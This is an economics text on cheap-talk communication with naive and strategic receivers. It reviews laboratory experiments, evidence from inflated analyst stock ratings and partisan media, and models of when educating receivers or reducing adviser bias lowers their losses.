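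The same people played both roles in this game. In the session for which individual records survive, four of the thirteen participants usually hid their type as senders but often believed the message as receivers. They evidently understood the reason to lie when they were senders. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that naivety may depend on the role a person plays.

Receivers can also trust messages too little. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, ran an experiment with 118 students in Taiwan in which states, messages and actions all ranged from 1 to 5. At the largest bias, receivers who heard "5" chose 3.4 on average, compared with 3 for a receiver who ignored the messages. The best reply to the senders' actual behaviour was 4, because senders rarely said "5" in the two lowest states. By that standard, receivers discounted the top message slightly too much.

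### How many steps do people take?

Cai and Wang used Crawford's level-k model, in which level-0 senders tell the truth, level-0 receivers believe them, and each higher level responds to the one below. They classified 32 people who had played 31 rounds with a bias of 4. They assigned a person to a type if it matched at least 60 per cent of that person's choices, allowing for small errors. The last type in the table responds optimally to what the other side actually did in the experiment.

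| Type | Messages in states 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Senders of this type | Actions after "1", "3", "5", "7", "9" | Receivers of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3 |
| Level 1 | 5, 7, 9, 9, 9 | 8 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 7 | 3 |
| Level 2 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 10 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 11 |
| Best reply to actual behaviour | 7, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 4 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 | 9 |
| Unclassified | – | 8 | – | 6 |

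Only about one person in ten was fully naive as a receiver. The two people who usually told the truth as senders also believed the messages they got as receivers. Naivety reduced expected points in both roles. A sender who always told the truth could expect 23 points per round, compared with 50 for the best strategy. A receiver who always believed the message could expect 58, compared with 77 for the best strategy.

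Some of these types are hard to tell apart. A level-2 sender and a sender who responds optimally to actual behaviour act differently only in state 1, and a level-2 receiver acts exactly like one playing the babbling equilibrium. The table is therefore better evidence of how many players are naive than of how sophisticated the others are.

Cai and Wang also tried a model in which strategic players know how many people of each type there are and respond in equilibrium, as in Crawford's 2003 paper. They assumed that 40 per cent of players in each role were strategic and divided the rest between levels 0 and 1. This model predicted far too much communication. The predicted correlation between state and action was 0.61, but the actual correlation in this group was 0.18. Cai and Wang attribute the gap to the amount of noise in people's choices, which the model leaves out. They got a close fit by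 assuming the unclassified people behaved like level 0 half the time and at random the other half, but they had no independent evidence for that assumption.

Random mistakes might explain overcommunication without any naivety. In a quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about each other but make mistakes, and the more a mistake would lower their payoff, the less often they make it. Cai and Wang fitted this model to the same data. It predicted a correlation of 0.33 between state and message (the actual figure was 0.38) and 0.18 between state and action. However, it predicted that senders would earn 23.5 points per round, and they actually earned 37.4. Receivers in this model cannot be systematically fooled, which may be why it underestimates the senders' earnings by so much.

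### What senders look at

Several kinds of reasoning can lead to the same message, so the message alone can't show how the sender chose it. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, therefore used a camera to record where senders looked on the screen every four milliseconds while deciding. In their game, the states, messages and actions are each numbered from 1 to 5, and both players know the bias, which is 0, 1 or 2. Participants played 45 rounds in groups of six, with changing partners.

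With no bias, truth-telling is an equilibrium, and senders almost always told the truth. With a bias of 1, the most informative equilibrium separates only state 1 from the rest, and with a bias of 2 the only equilibrium is babbling. When the bias was positive, senders said "1" in only 8 per cent of 208 rounds, but their messages were still more informative than they would be in any equilibrium.

A sender who plays as the theory describes should study the receiver's payoffs as well as her own and consider what she would do in other states. Wang and colleagues found that senders looked more at their own payoffs than at the receiver's, and focused too much on the payoffs for the true state. Senders also tended to look at the payoffs relevant to their level of reasoning. Level-0 senders looked at the payoffs if the receiver's action matched the state, while level-1 senders looked at the payoffs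 if the action exceeded the state by the bias.

Senders' pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies. Pupils widen under both stress and mental effort, so this could reflect either guilt or the difficulty of working out what lie to tell. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because guilt alone would not explain why senders at different levels looked at different payoffs. They calculate that receivers who had seen the eye-tracking data along with the messages could have earned 16 to 21 per cent more.

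Hsieh and Wang repeated the five-state game without eye-tracking and estimated the levels statistically. They classed 39 per cent of senders as level 1, and between 12 and 14 per cent as level 0. The same people then played a version with three states. The level-1 share fell to 25 per cent and the level-2 share rose, while the level-0 share hardly changed. Hsieh and Wang conclude that people reason further in simpler games. But everyone played the three-state game second, after 20 rounds of practice, so experience may explain part of the change.

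### Naive receivers or honest senders?

People may also overcommunicate because they dislike lying. Kartik's model of lying costs produces informative, inflated messages even when no receiver is naive, and there is good evidence that many people dislike lying. In Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiment, senders lied more often when they gained more from it and when the receiver lost less. People were also less willing to take a selfish action that involved a lie than one that led to the same payoffs without lying.

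Other experiments have no receiver. Participants privately roll a die and are paid more for reporting a higher number. Many don't report the highest number, even though only the experimenter would lose money if they lied. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined new experiments with a review of earlier ones and concluded that people dislike lying and want to look honest.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart from senders' behaviour, because a level-0 sender and a very honest one both tell the truth, and a moderate dislike of lying leads to the same sort of overstatement as a few steps of reasoning. Receivers' behaviour is more revealing, because if senders merely disliked lying and every receiver was strategic, receivers would allow for any remaining exaggeration and be right on average. The overshooting in Cai and Wang's data is therefore evidence that at least some receivers are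 naive, though it does not rule out honest senders.

In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) designed an experiment to compare the two explanations in the same people. Each of the 240 students they recruited in Hong Kong completed three tasks. In the first, a sender learns whether a colour is blue or green and can say "blue", "green" or "either blue or green". The receiver then chooses X, Y or Z. The table gives the points each player earns.

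| Receiver's choice | Sender's points if blue | Receiver's points if blue | Sender's points if green | Receiver's points if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both players want X when the colour is blue. When it is green, the receiver wants Y, but Y is the worst outcome for the sender, who would prefer the safe option Z. In the only equilibrium outcome, the receiver learns nothing and always chooses Z, which gives him 50 points.

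To find out why senders chose their messages, Lafky and colleagues put 160 of the students in teams of two. Each teammate first wrote down how they expected the receivers to respond to each message, which message the team should send and why. The teammates then read each other's answers and chose separately. The computer carried out one of their choices at random, so each teammate had a reason to explain their thinking properly.

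Receivers earned 57.6 points on average, so there was overcommunication. When the colour was blue, 93 per cent of senders said "blue". When it was green, 4 per cent said "green", 43 per cent lied and said "blue", and 53 per cent said "either".

Senders were truthful 80 per cent of the time overall, but only 6 per cent of their written explanations mentioned a wish to be honest for its own sake, while 95 per cent mentioned payoffs. Nearly two thirds of senders expected receivers to choose X after "blue" and Z after "either". For a sender with those beliefs, "either" is the most profitable message when the colour is green, because it leads to 50 points and a lie leads to 30. Given the senders' stated beliefs, 85 per cent of messages were the most profitable ones available. Only 7 per cent of senders expected receivers to behave as they do in equilibrium.

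In this task the true message was usually also the most profitable one, so the most informative cases are those in which a sender gave up points. When the colour was green, 30 per cent of messages were not the most profitable given the sender's beliefs, and four fifths of these were lies. If senders had given up points mainly because they disliked lying, most of these messages would have been true.

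Receivers mostly read the messages literally. After "blue", 62 per cent chose X, which was sensible because the colour was blue three quarters of the time, so X was worth about 62 points on average. After "either", 49 per cent chose Z, although senders who said "either" had seen green 92 per cent of the time and Y would have earned about 74 points. These receivers believed a true but vague statement without asking why the sender was vague, much like the naive receivers in disclosure experiments.

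The second task was closer to Crawford's model of lying about intentions. The sender announced which of two actions she would take, and then both players acted at the same time. She won if their actions matched, and the receiver won if they differed. Among the teams, receivers earned almost exactly their equilibrium payoff. About 64 per cent of senders expected receivers to believe them, as Crawford's Believers do, and 30 per cent expected receivers to assume the opposite, as his Inverters do. Honesty may have mattered more here, because 77 per cent of the choices that did not fit the sender's beliefs were truthful.

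In the third task, each student saw two dice and reported the lower number, earning more for a higher report. Only 28 per cent told the truth. If a dislike of lying explained overcommunication, these students should also have been more truthful than the others in the first task. They were only slightly more truthful, at 89 per cent compared with 75 per cent for those who lied about the dice. In most statistical tests on individual senders, honesty about the dice did not significantly predict honesty in either of the other tasks.

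Lafky and colleagues conclude that strategic thinking is the main cause of overcommunication. Their evidence from beliefs and written reasons supports this well. The comparison with the dice task is weaker, because it rests on 78 senders. The estimated link between honesty in the first and third tasks was positive and just short of statistical significance, so honesty may still have a moderate effect.

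They also tested for altruism by telling senders whether the current round would count towards the receiver's pay. Senders were truthful in 81 per cent of rounds when it did and 79 per cent when it did not. This suggests that concern for the receiver had little effect, at least with stakes of this size.

Other work also points to the importance of strategic thinking. In a 2016 experiment on vague language, Daniel Wood estimated participants' levels of reasoning and the share who were honest, and found that limited reasoning explained more of the communication than honesty did. Matthias Sutter found in 2009 that a significant share of senders told the truth because they expected receivers not to believe it, so a count of true messages overstates how many people are honest.

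### Does experience cure it?

Overcommunication did not fade as people played in Cai and Wang's longest session, as it should have if it came from unfamiliarity with the game. The correlation between state and message was 0.24 in the first five rounds and 0.34 in the last six. Receivers' earnings were no closer to the equilibrium level at the end than at the start. Kawagoe and Takizawa likewise found no movement towards equilibrium over 13 rounds.

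Participants in Cai and Wang's experiment saw only their own results and never met the same partner twice, which may have limited what they learned. Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle (2001) gave participants more to learn from. Six senders and six receivers played 60 rounds, and after each round everyone saw what all the senders had known and said. Cai and Wang report that senders in this earlier experiment revealed their information less often over time, and receivers became less gullible.

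Even then, some naive behaviour survived. Blume, Lai and Lim point to a game in which receivers kept following recommendations that revealed the state and were clearly bad for them. In the last five of its 40 rounds, one type of sender got her favourite outcome every time, although no equilibrium of the game includes it. But Battaglini and Makarov, who studied senders with one or two receivers, found that learning tended to correct such departures from equilibrium. Overall, the evidence suggests that experience helps when people can see how senders in general behave, but only slowly and incompletely.

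Receivers aren't necessarily safer when they deal with the same sender repeatedly, because a malevolent sender can build trust with early true reports, as in Ettinger and Jehiel's 2021 experiment.

Experience can also make messages worse. Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders with privately known biases advise one receiver about a number between −100 and 100. Senders could name any whole number from −150 to 150, so they could exaggerate beyond every possible state. They exaggerated more over the course of 24 or 32 rounds, and communication gradually broke down. Receivers coped quite well by averaging the two messages. This pattern resembles the escalation in the theory, but senders exaggerated much less than either a level-k model or a model of learning from experience predicted.

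### Inflation and the share of naive receivers

None of these experiments directly tests the most surprising prediction of Kartik and colleagues, that senders exaggerate more when fewer receivers are naive. The experimenters estimated afterward how many people were naive, rather than setting the naive share themselves and telling senders what it was.

The short scales would have hidden the effect anyway. When half of receivers are naive, the model with a highest claim predicts that a strategic sender bunches over a range 2.4 times her bias. With Cai and Wang's bias of 4, that range is 9.6, but their scale runs only from 1 to 9, so she would make the top claim in every state. She would do the same if only a quarter of receivers were naive. The heavy use of "9" is consistent with the model, but it is weak evidence of how many receivers senders thought were naive.

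A direct test could use a long scale and replace some receivers with computer programs that act as if every message were literally true. The experimenter would tell senders and human receivers what share of receivers were programs. With a bias of 1, strategic senders should overstate by about 2 when half of the receivers are programs and by about 4 when a quarter are. Level-k senders would not change their messages, so the experiment would also help distinguish the two models.

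In *Cheap talk and honesty*, Fries describes a recent experiment in which a receiver guesses a secret number after hearing advice from a sender with different interests. The treatments varied whether the sender could give informed advice and how much mental effort the receiver needed to respond to it in a sophisticated way. Receivers differed widely in how they reacted to informed advice. A follow-up study, registered to run from April to December 2026, investigates why.

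## Are investors and voters deceived in practice?

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know the true state, so they can't measure exaggeration directly. But they can compare how two audiences respond to the same message. If both are strategic and equally well informed, they should draw the same conclusion. Stock recommendations are a good test because researchers have records of both the ratings and the trades that follow.

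### Why ratings lean towards "buy"

Brokerage firms employ analysts to rate shares, usually on a five-point scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Kartik and colleagues list three conflicts of interest from the finance literature. Analysts may want to win investment banking business for their firm, earn it trading commissions, or please the managers who give them information. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) explains why commissions encourage optimistic ratings. Any investor can act on a "buy", but a "sell" mostly concerns people who already own the share, since selling a share one doesn't own is hard.

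The conflict of interest is strongest for affiliated analysts, whose bank underwrites the company's securities, meaning it sells the company's new shares or bonds to investors. Malmendier and Shanthikumar collected 121,130 ratings of companies on the New York Stock Exchange from October 1993 to December 2002.

| Analysts | Strong sell | Sell | Hold | Buy | Strong buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated | 0.7% | 1.6% | 25.7% | 39.6% | 32.4% |
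| Unaffiliated | 1.8% | 3.0% | 37.8% | 32.3% | 25.2% |
| At firms that never underwrite | 3.9% | 4.3% | 36.6% | 28.0% | 27.2% |

The skew doesn't prove that analysts misreport their views, because they have some choice over which companies to cover and may choose those they like.

### The Blodget case

In Henry Blodget's case, private e-mails show what the analysts thought. According to the SEC's *Complaint*, a 1 on Merrill Lynch's scale meant that the analyst expected the share to rise by more than 20 per cent, and a 3 that the analyst expected it to move by less than 10 per cent either way. In September 2000 a junior analyst told a banking client that the scale ran from 1 to 5, "but we don't cover anything below a 3". Blodget estimated that in the year to November 2000 his group worked on banking deals that brought in about $115 million.

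Merrill Lynch gave InfoSpace, an internet services company, its top rating for both the short and the long run from January to December 2000, while InfoSpace's share price fell from $140 to under $14. Merrill's analyst Henry Blodget called the stock a "powder keg" in a July e-mail and a "piece of junk" in October.

The e-mails about GoTo.com, an internet advertising company, show that the analysts had two audiences in mind. Before the first report, a junior analyst objected to a proposed rating because ordinary clients would lose their retirement savings. In January 2001 Blodget rated the share 3 for the short run and 1 for the long run. When an institutional client asked him that day what was interesting about GoTo "except banking fees", he answered "nothin". That May, GoTo's executives said they were leaning towards another bank for a share issue. Within hours an analyst had drafted a downgrade,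 which Merrill Lynch published on the day GoTo announced its underwriters.

These are the regulator's allegations, which Blodget settled without admitting or denying. He agreed to pay $4 million and accept a permanent ban from the industry, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003).

The e-mails are good evidence about the sender but provide little evidence of how investors read the ratings. CNNfn's *Merrill settles complaint* (2001) reports that Merrill Lynch paid $400,000 to a paediatrician who claimed to have lost half a million dollars because of Blodget's "buy" rating on InfoSpace. He may have believed the rating, but a settlement can't establish that, and one client's case doesn't show how investors in general read ratings.

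### How two groups of traders read the same rating

Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested this with trading records. They treated trades below $20,000 as coming from individuals and trades above $50,000 as coming from institutions, and left out those in between. They based the cut-offs on a three-month sample from 1990–91 that identified the traders.

Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so they classified trades by which side started them. They counted a trade as buyer-started if its price was close to what sellers were asking. The imbalance is the number of buyer-started trades minus the number of seller-started trades, divided by their sum. For example, 60 buyer-started trades and 40 seller-started trades give an imbalance of 0.2. They compared each day's imbalance with the average for the same share, year and trade size, and measured the difference in standard deviations.

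The next table gives the trading response to 86,962 ratings from February 1994 to July 2001, summed over the day of the rating and the day after. Positive numbers mean unusual buying. An analyst counts as affiliated if her bank helped underwrite the company's initial public offering within the past five years or a later share issue within the past two. Affiliated analysts issued too few "sell" ratings for a reliable estimate.

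| Rating | Large trades, unaffiliated analyst | Small trades, unaffiliated analyst | Large trades, affiliated analyst | Small trades, affiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | 0.11 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Buy | 0.01 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| Hold | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sell | −0.12 | −0.14 | – | – |
| Strong sell | −0.10 | −0.11 | – | – |

When the analyst was unaffiliated, large traders bought after a "strong buy", did nothing unusual after a "buy" and sold after a "hold", treating each rating as if it were one step lower. Small traders took the ratings literally. When the analyst was affiliated, large traders did not buy even after a "strong buy", while small traders bought about as much as they did when the analyst was unaffiliated. The published version, *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (2007), reports the same pattern.

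A downgrade from "strong buy" to "buy" is bad news, even though "buy" sounds favourable. After such downgrades, large traders sold (−0.08) and small traders bought (0.05).

These are average tendencies. Ratings explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in either group's trading, so they are little help in predicting what any particular small investor does. Trade size also identifies investors imperfectly, because an institution can split a large order into small ones, but that would probably shrink the measured difference between the groups rather than create it.

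### What literal reading cost

Malmendier and Shanthikumar calculated the return from buying every share rated "buy" or "strong buy" and selling short every share rated "sell" or "strong sell". Over the next year, an investor who followed affiliated analysts' ratings in this way would have earned 17.8 per cent less than expected, given how the shares usually moved with the market. With unaffiliated analysts' ratings, the shortfall was 4.5 per cent.

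The size of the gap depends on the comparison. Among companies that had recently issued shares, following affiliated analysts returned 11.5 per cent over a year and following unaffiliated ones returned 13.8 per cent. Buying shares in every such company when it issued them returned 15.8 per cent. Part of the larger gap therefore probably reflects the kind of company that affiliated analysts cover. Small traders still did worse than large ones, whose trades earned 4 to 5 percentage points a year more per dollar traded around a rating.

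### Could something other than naivety explain it?

Small investors may not know which analysts are affiliated, since finding out takes time. This could explain why they treat affiliated and unaffiliated analysts alike, but not why they take the average rating literally when fewer than one rating in twenty is a "sell". They could also have favoured firms that never underwrite, which are easier to identify. If anything, they responded slightly less to positive ratings from these firms, although the difference is of borderline statistical significance.

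Trading costs don't explain the pattern well either. A cost per trade should discourage small investors from acting on a mild signal, yet they responded to "buy" about ten times as strongly as large traders did. Small investors can't easily sell a share they don't own after a "hold", but as a group they sold about as heavily as large traders after a "sell".

Large traders traded most heavily on the day of the rating, which suggests they had not learned of it early and traded beforehand. In the five trading days before a downgrade to "buy", they were still buying the share, and they started selling only when the downgrade came out.

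Attention is an explanation that is harder to rule out. Any rating brings a share to investors' notice, and someone who has just noticed a share is more likely to buy it than to own it already. Malmendier and Shanthikumar reply that investors who follow ratings closely enough to trade on them should also notice how few are "sell". But an investor who looks up one share at a time may never see the overall distribution. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's own results for the smallest trades, up to $5,000, fit the attention explanation quite well. Investors making these trades bought after "hold" (0.07) as well as after "buy" and "strong buy", and did not sell after "sell" or "strong sell". Attention alone does not explain trades between $5,000 and $20,000, where the response followed the wording of the ratings all the way down the scale.

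Small investors might also have understood how a conflict of interest works but trusted analysts to resist it. Their trading after the scandals provides a test of this. From May to December 2002, after New York State had brought its case against Merrill Lynch, small traders sold after "hold" ratings and no longer bought after "buy" or "strong buy". They still bought after a "buy" from a firm that never underwrote. This suggests that many small investors could discount ratings for analysts' motives once they took those motives seriously. Analysts were changing their ratings too, however, so the test is a rough one. Of the 154 "sell" and "strong sell" ratings that analysts affiliated through share issues gave in the whole period, 69 came in 2002.

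Whether misplaced trust counts as naivety depends on the model. A fully strategic receiver knows the sender's bias, so anyone who underestimates it is not fully strategic. But such a receiver may still reason correctly from a wrong belief, in which case accurate information about the bias would correct the mistake. Information alone would not be enough for someone who never considers why an analyst says "buy".

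### One message for each audience

Analysts who know that their audiences differ may address them separately. Besides rating stocks, they forecast companies' earnings. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, found that large traders followed changes in these forecasts and small traders did not. Forecasts are harder to interpret than ratings, and a company's results soon show whether the forecasts were right.

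Comparing an analyst's rating of a company with her earnings forecast is a way to tell bias from honest optimism. An analyst who sincerely overestimates the company should be too positive in both. One who wants small investors to buy has reason to inflate only the rating. She may even lower the forecast shortly before results come out, so that the company's managers can beat it.

Affiliated analysts set their ratings above the average of other recent ratings 69 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for unaffiliated analysts, yet their earnings forecasts were lower on average. Unaffiliated analysts who gave more positive ratings also made more positive forecasts, as we would expect if their optimism were honest, but affiliated analysts who gave more positive ratings made less positive forecasts. Some of the affiliated analysts' optimism may still be honest, but honest optimism can't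 explain this reversal.

Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who combined high ratings with low forecasts were less accurate about the companies concerned, but that doing so helped them keep their jobs or avoid demotion the following year. Analysts can also use private contact to give different audiences different information. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, cite earlier findings that analysts pass useful information to fund managers through social networks, while their public ratings encourage retail investors to trade.

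In the model with a pool of receivers, the sender has only one message, which everyone hears, and she inflates it until the average response suits her. With a second channel, she can inform the strategic receivers directly, so she has less reason to make the public rating informative.

### How large is the naive share?

The evidence matches the models with naive receivers in several ways. Analysts inflate their ratings, and do so more when their conflict of interest is greater. Some investors discount the ratings and adjust for the analyst's affiliation, while others take them literally and lose money. Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out that such different responses to the same rating are hard to explain if every investor is rational and merely unsure whether the analyst is biased, as in Morgan and Stocken's model.

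However, we can't determine the naive share, α, from the data. It is surely too simple to assume that all small traders are naive and all large ones strategic, but we can estimate α if we do. On an average day, small trades in one of these shares came to about $0.56 million and large trades to $12.2 million. Weighted by money, α is about 4 per cent, and the formula b/α implies that analysts overstate by about 23 times their bias. Weighted by the number of trades, α is 59 per cent and the overstatement is only 1.7 times the bias.

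The most common rating among unaffiliated analysts was "hold", whereas the first figure implies that almost every rating would be at the top of a five-point scale. Perhaps analysts care about the number of clients who trade as well as the money involved, or concern for their reputation discourages them from inflating ratings, much as a cost of lying would.

Competition did not visibly reduce the inflation in affiliated analysts' ratings, which were further above the average when more analysts had recently rated the share. Widely rated shares differ from others in many ways, so competition may not have caused the extra optimism. But the pattern fits the argument from disclosure games that a second adviser with the same bias doesn't protect a naive receiver.

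### Partisan news and voters

Voters also hear from biased senders, but a vote is harder to interpret than a trade because researchers can't say which vote was a mistake. In *The Fox News Effect*, Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) studied the spread of the conservative Fox News Channel, which began broadcasting in October 1996 and was carried by cable companies in about a fifth of American towns by November 2000. After they accounted for differences between towns, the channel's availability seemed largely random. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns with the channel than in towns without it. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded between 3 and 28 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience.

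This is strong evidence that slanted news changed votes, but not that it fooled anyone. Viewers may have needed time to learn how slanted the channel was, and DellaVigna and Kaplan accept that the effect could be temporary learning by rational voters. Even viewers who knew the slant exactly might have changed their votes. A biased sender can't shift a strategic audience's average belief, but a vote depends only on which side of a threshold the belief falls. For the same reason, the consultant in Senkov and Kerman's example usually got her way even with a company whose beliefs were correct.

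A better test is whether voters discount an endorsement more when the newspaper is more biased. Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, compared voters' intentions before and after newspapers endorsed a presidential candidate. Endorsements won support for the candidate, but a left-leaning paper's endorsement of a Democrat had less influence than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper. The same held in reverse for Republicans. Readers therefore made some allowance for a paper's leanings, as large traders did for an analyst's affiliation. Nobody knows how much an endorsement should have moved them, so it is uncertain whether they allowed enough.

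## Who gains from naive receivers, and would educating them help?

Small investors who take "buy" literally lose money, and teaching them that analysts exaggerate could help some and harm others. In Ottaviani and Squintani's model, where the scale of claims has a maximum, a naive receiver who learns to see through the sender is better off, but the sender then exaggerates more to those who are still naive.

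### What each side loses

In that model, naive receivers overspend by b/α in low states and spend the upper limit, U, in a top range of length bK, where K depends only on the naive share. When at least a quarter of receivers are naive, the expected squared error of a naive receiver is

(1 − bK/U)(b/α)² + (bK/U)(bK)²/3.

Strategic receivers make errors only in the top range, where they spend the midpoint. Their expected squared error is

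(bK/U)(bK)²/12.

Putting U = 10 and b = 1 into these formulas gives the losses below. The last row uses the two-interval equilibrium.

| Naive share α | Naive receiver's loss | Strategic receiver's loss | Average receiver's loss | Adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | – | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 3/4 | 1.64 | 0.04 | 1.24 | 0.36 |
| 1/2 | 3.50 | 0.12 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 7.22 | 0.29 | 2.60 | 1.90 |
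| 1/4 | 11.73 | 0.53 | 3.33 | 2.73 |
| 0 | – | 3.08 | 3.08 | 4.08 |

Strategic receivers gain a great deal from having naive ones around, and so does the adviser.

Ottaviani and Squintani prove that each kind of receiver does worse as the naive share falls. Naive receivers do worse because the adviser overstates by more, and strategic receivers do worse because she reveals fewer states. The average loss could still fall, because a smaller naive share also means fewer receivers in the group with large losses and more in the group with small ones. In the example, the average loss rises from 0.93 when everyone is naive to 3.33 when a quarter are.

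By then a naive receiver would do better to ignore the adviser. If he spent 5 whatever he heard, he would lose 8.33 instead of 11.73. Ignoring the adviser is better whenever the naive share is below about 31 per cent, but only because the bias is large relative to the range of budgets. If budgets ran from 0 to 100 and a quarter of receivers were naive, a naive receiver would lose about 15.6 by listening and 833 by ignoring the adviser.

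A longer range also widens the gap between the two groups' losses. When half of receivers are naive, extending the range from 10 to 100 raises a naive receiver's loss from 3.50 to 3.95 and cuts a strategic receiver's from 0.12 to 0.01. The adviser now reveals a larger share of states, and those are the states in which she overstates by the full 2.

### Why believing everything can beat believing nothing blindly

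An all-naive audience loses less (0.93) than an all-strategic one (3.08). A naive receiver in effect lets the adviser set the budget, up to a ceiling of 10. He overspends by 1 in most states, but his spending follows the state exactly. A strategic receiver spends the right amount on average but knows only whether the right budget is below or above 3.

Dessein (2002) shows in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal does better to delegate a decision to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

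*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani 2000), a draft written with funding from Britain's financial regulator, compares delegation with cheap talk for uniform states and squared losses. Under delegation without a ceiling, the receiver loses b², which is less than he loses in the best cheap-talk equilibrium whenever that equilibrium conveys any information. In the example, communication stops when the bias reaches 2.5, but delegation still beats an uninformed guess until the bias reaches about 2.89. The best ceiling for a bias of 1 is 9, which reduces the loss to 0.87, but only a receiver who knows the bias can choose it.

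A strategic receiver can't get these gains by deciding to believe the adviser. Once she told him how much she wanted him to spend, he would do better to spend 1 less, and she knows it. Delegation works because he gives up the chance to second-guess her. A naive receiver is committed in the same way, but not by choice.

### Teaching some of the audience

Suppose an adviser has 1,000 clients, half of them naive, and sends them all the same report. A course then turns 250 of the naive clients into strategic ones. Once the adviser has adjusted, the average loss per client rises from 1.81 to 3.33. The loss falls from 3.50 to 0.53 for the 250 who took the course, but it rises from 3.50 to 11.73 for the 250 who are still naive and from 0.12 to 0.53 for the 500 who were already strategic.

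Each client is still better off taking the course, because his own choice hardly affects the naive share, and at any given share a strategic receiver loses less than a naive one. The harm from his choice falls on other people. In Crawford's game of opposed interests, by contrast, Sophisticated players protect Mortals once enough players are Sophisticated.

Ottaviani also asks what happens if receivers can pay to become strategic. When claims have no upper limit, a naive receiver loses b²/α² and a strategic one loses nothing. If becoming strategic costs c, receivers are therefore indifferent when α = b/√c. With b = 1 and c = 4, half of receivers pay 4 to become strategic, and the other half stay naive and lose 4. Everyone would be better off if nobody could learn, since each would then lose only 1. This balance is fragile because if a few more receivers learned, the adviser would exaggerate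 more, which would give the remaining naive receivers a stronger reason to learn too.

Without an upper limit on the receiver's action, the average receiver's loss is b²/α, so educating only some receivers always raises it. Ottaviani suspected his conclusion might not hold in the more realistic case with a limit. In the example with a limit of 10, it holds as long as at least a quarter of receivers remain naive.

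If a quarter of clients are naive, educating them all lowers the average loss across clients slightly, from 3.33 to 3.08. If half are naive, it raises the average loss from 1.81 to 3.08. In that case, the formerly naive clients' loss falls a little, from 3.50 to 3.08, but clients who were already strategic lose most of the information they used to get from the adviser.

A cruder lesson may work better. If the naive half learned only to subtract 2 from every claim, their gain would slightly outweigh the harm to strategic receivers, and the average loss would fall from 1.81 to 1.73. Telling naive receivers to ignore the adviser is riskier, because her fear that they will overspend restrains her. If the naive quarter in the table ignored her, their own loss would fall from 11.73 to 8.33, but strategic receivers' loss would return to 3.08 and the average would rise to 4.40.

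### Reducing the bias

A smaller bias helps both naive and strategic receivers. When half of receivers are naive, halving the bias to 0.5 cuts a naive receiver's loss from 3.50 to 0.94 and a strategic receiver's from 0.12 to 0.01. The adviser then overstates by only 1 and reveals every state below 8.8. Ottaviani and Squintani therefore suggest that cutting the links between experts and interest groups, for example by setting up independent expert bodies, may be better than educating the audience.

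In finance, the usual proposal for dealing with analysts' conflicts of interest is to separate research from investment banking. Kartik and colleagues point out that under the standard theory, regulators have no reason to require this. If every investor is strategic, bias only makes analysts less informative, so a bank would gain by removing the conflict voluntarily. When some investors are naive, the bank can deceive them systematically and may prefer to keep the conflict.

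Ottaviani uses the same reasoning to explain why sellers of financial products pay commissions to advisers. In the budget example, average spending exceeds the right amount by 0.95 when everyone is naive, by 0.90 when half are and by 0.80 when a quarter are. Fewer people overspend as the naive share falls, but each overspends by more. Educating only some of the naive people therefore does little to weaken the seller's incentive to bias the adviser.

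Kartik and his co-authors conclude that mandatory separation would protect naive investors without affecting sophisticated ones, who can decode the reports anyway. This holds when claims have no upper limit. When the scale of possible claims is short, sophisticated investors would gain too, because analysts would group fewer states together at the top.

Separating research from investment banking would reduce bias only to the extent that the bias comes from banking. In Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data, analysts at firms that never underwrite rated 55 per cent of shares "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 72 per cent for affiliated analysts. Some of the optimism at firms that never underwrite may come from trading commissions, which separation would leave in place.

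The receiver can also offset the bias by paying the adviser more when she reports a low figure. In the running example, Ottaviani's formula gives her a payment of 2(10 − x), measured in the same units as the losses. She then has no reason to exaggerate, and a strategic receiver learns every state. But the payment averages 10, while the information saves him only 3.08. He could pay less if the adviser had to pay him in some states, but few clients could insist on that.

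In Ottaviani's model, a regulator who reduces an adviser's bias does not weaken her incentive to find out the facts, because the value of better information to her does not depend on her bias. The model does not consider that the payments that create the bias may also fund the research.

### Disclosing the conflict of interest

Many regulators leave the conflict in place but require advisers to disclose it. (A rule that requires exact statements is no substitute, because an adviser who can lie could comply with an exact falsehood. Deversi and colleagues studied such a rule for senders who can't lie.) If receivers already know the bias, as in most of the models so far, strategic receivers learn nothing new from disclosure and fully naive ones don't use it. Disclosure matters when receivers are unsure how biased the adviser is.

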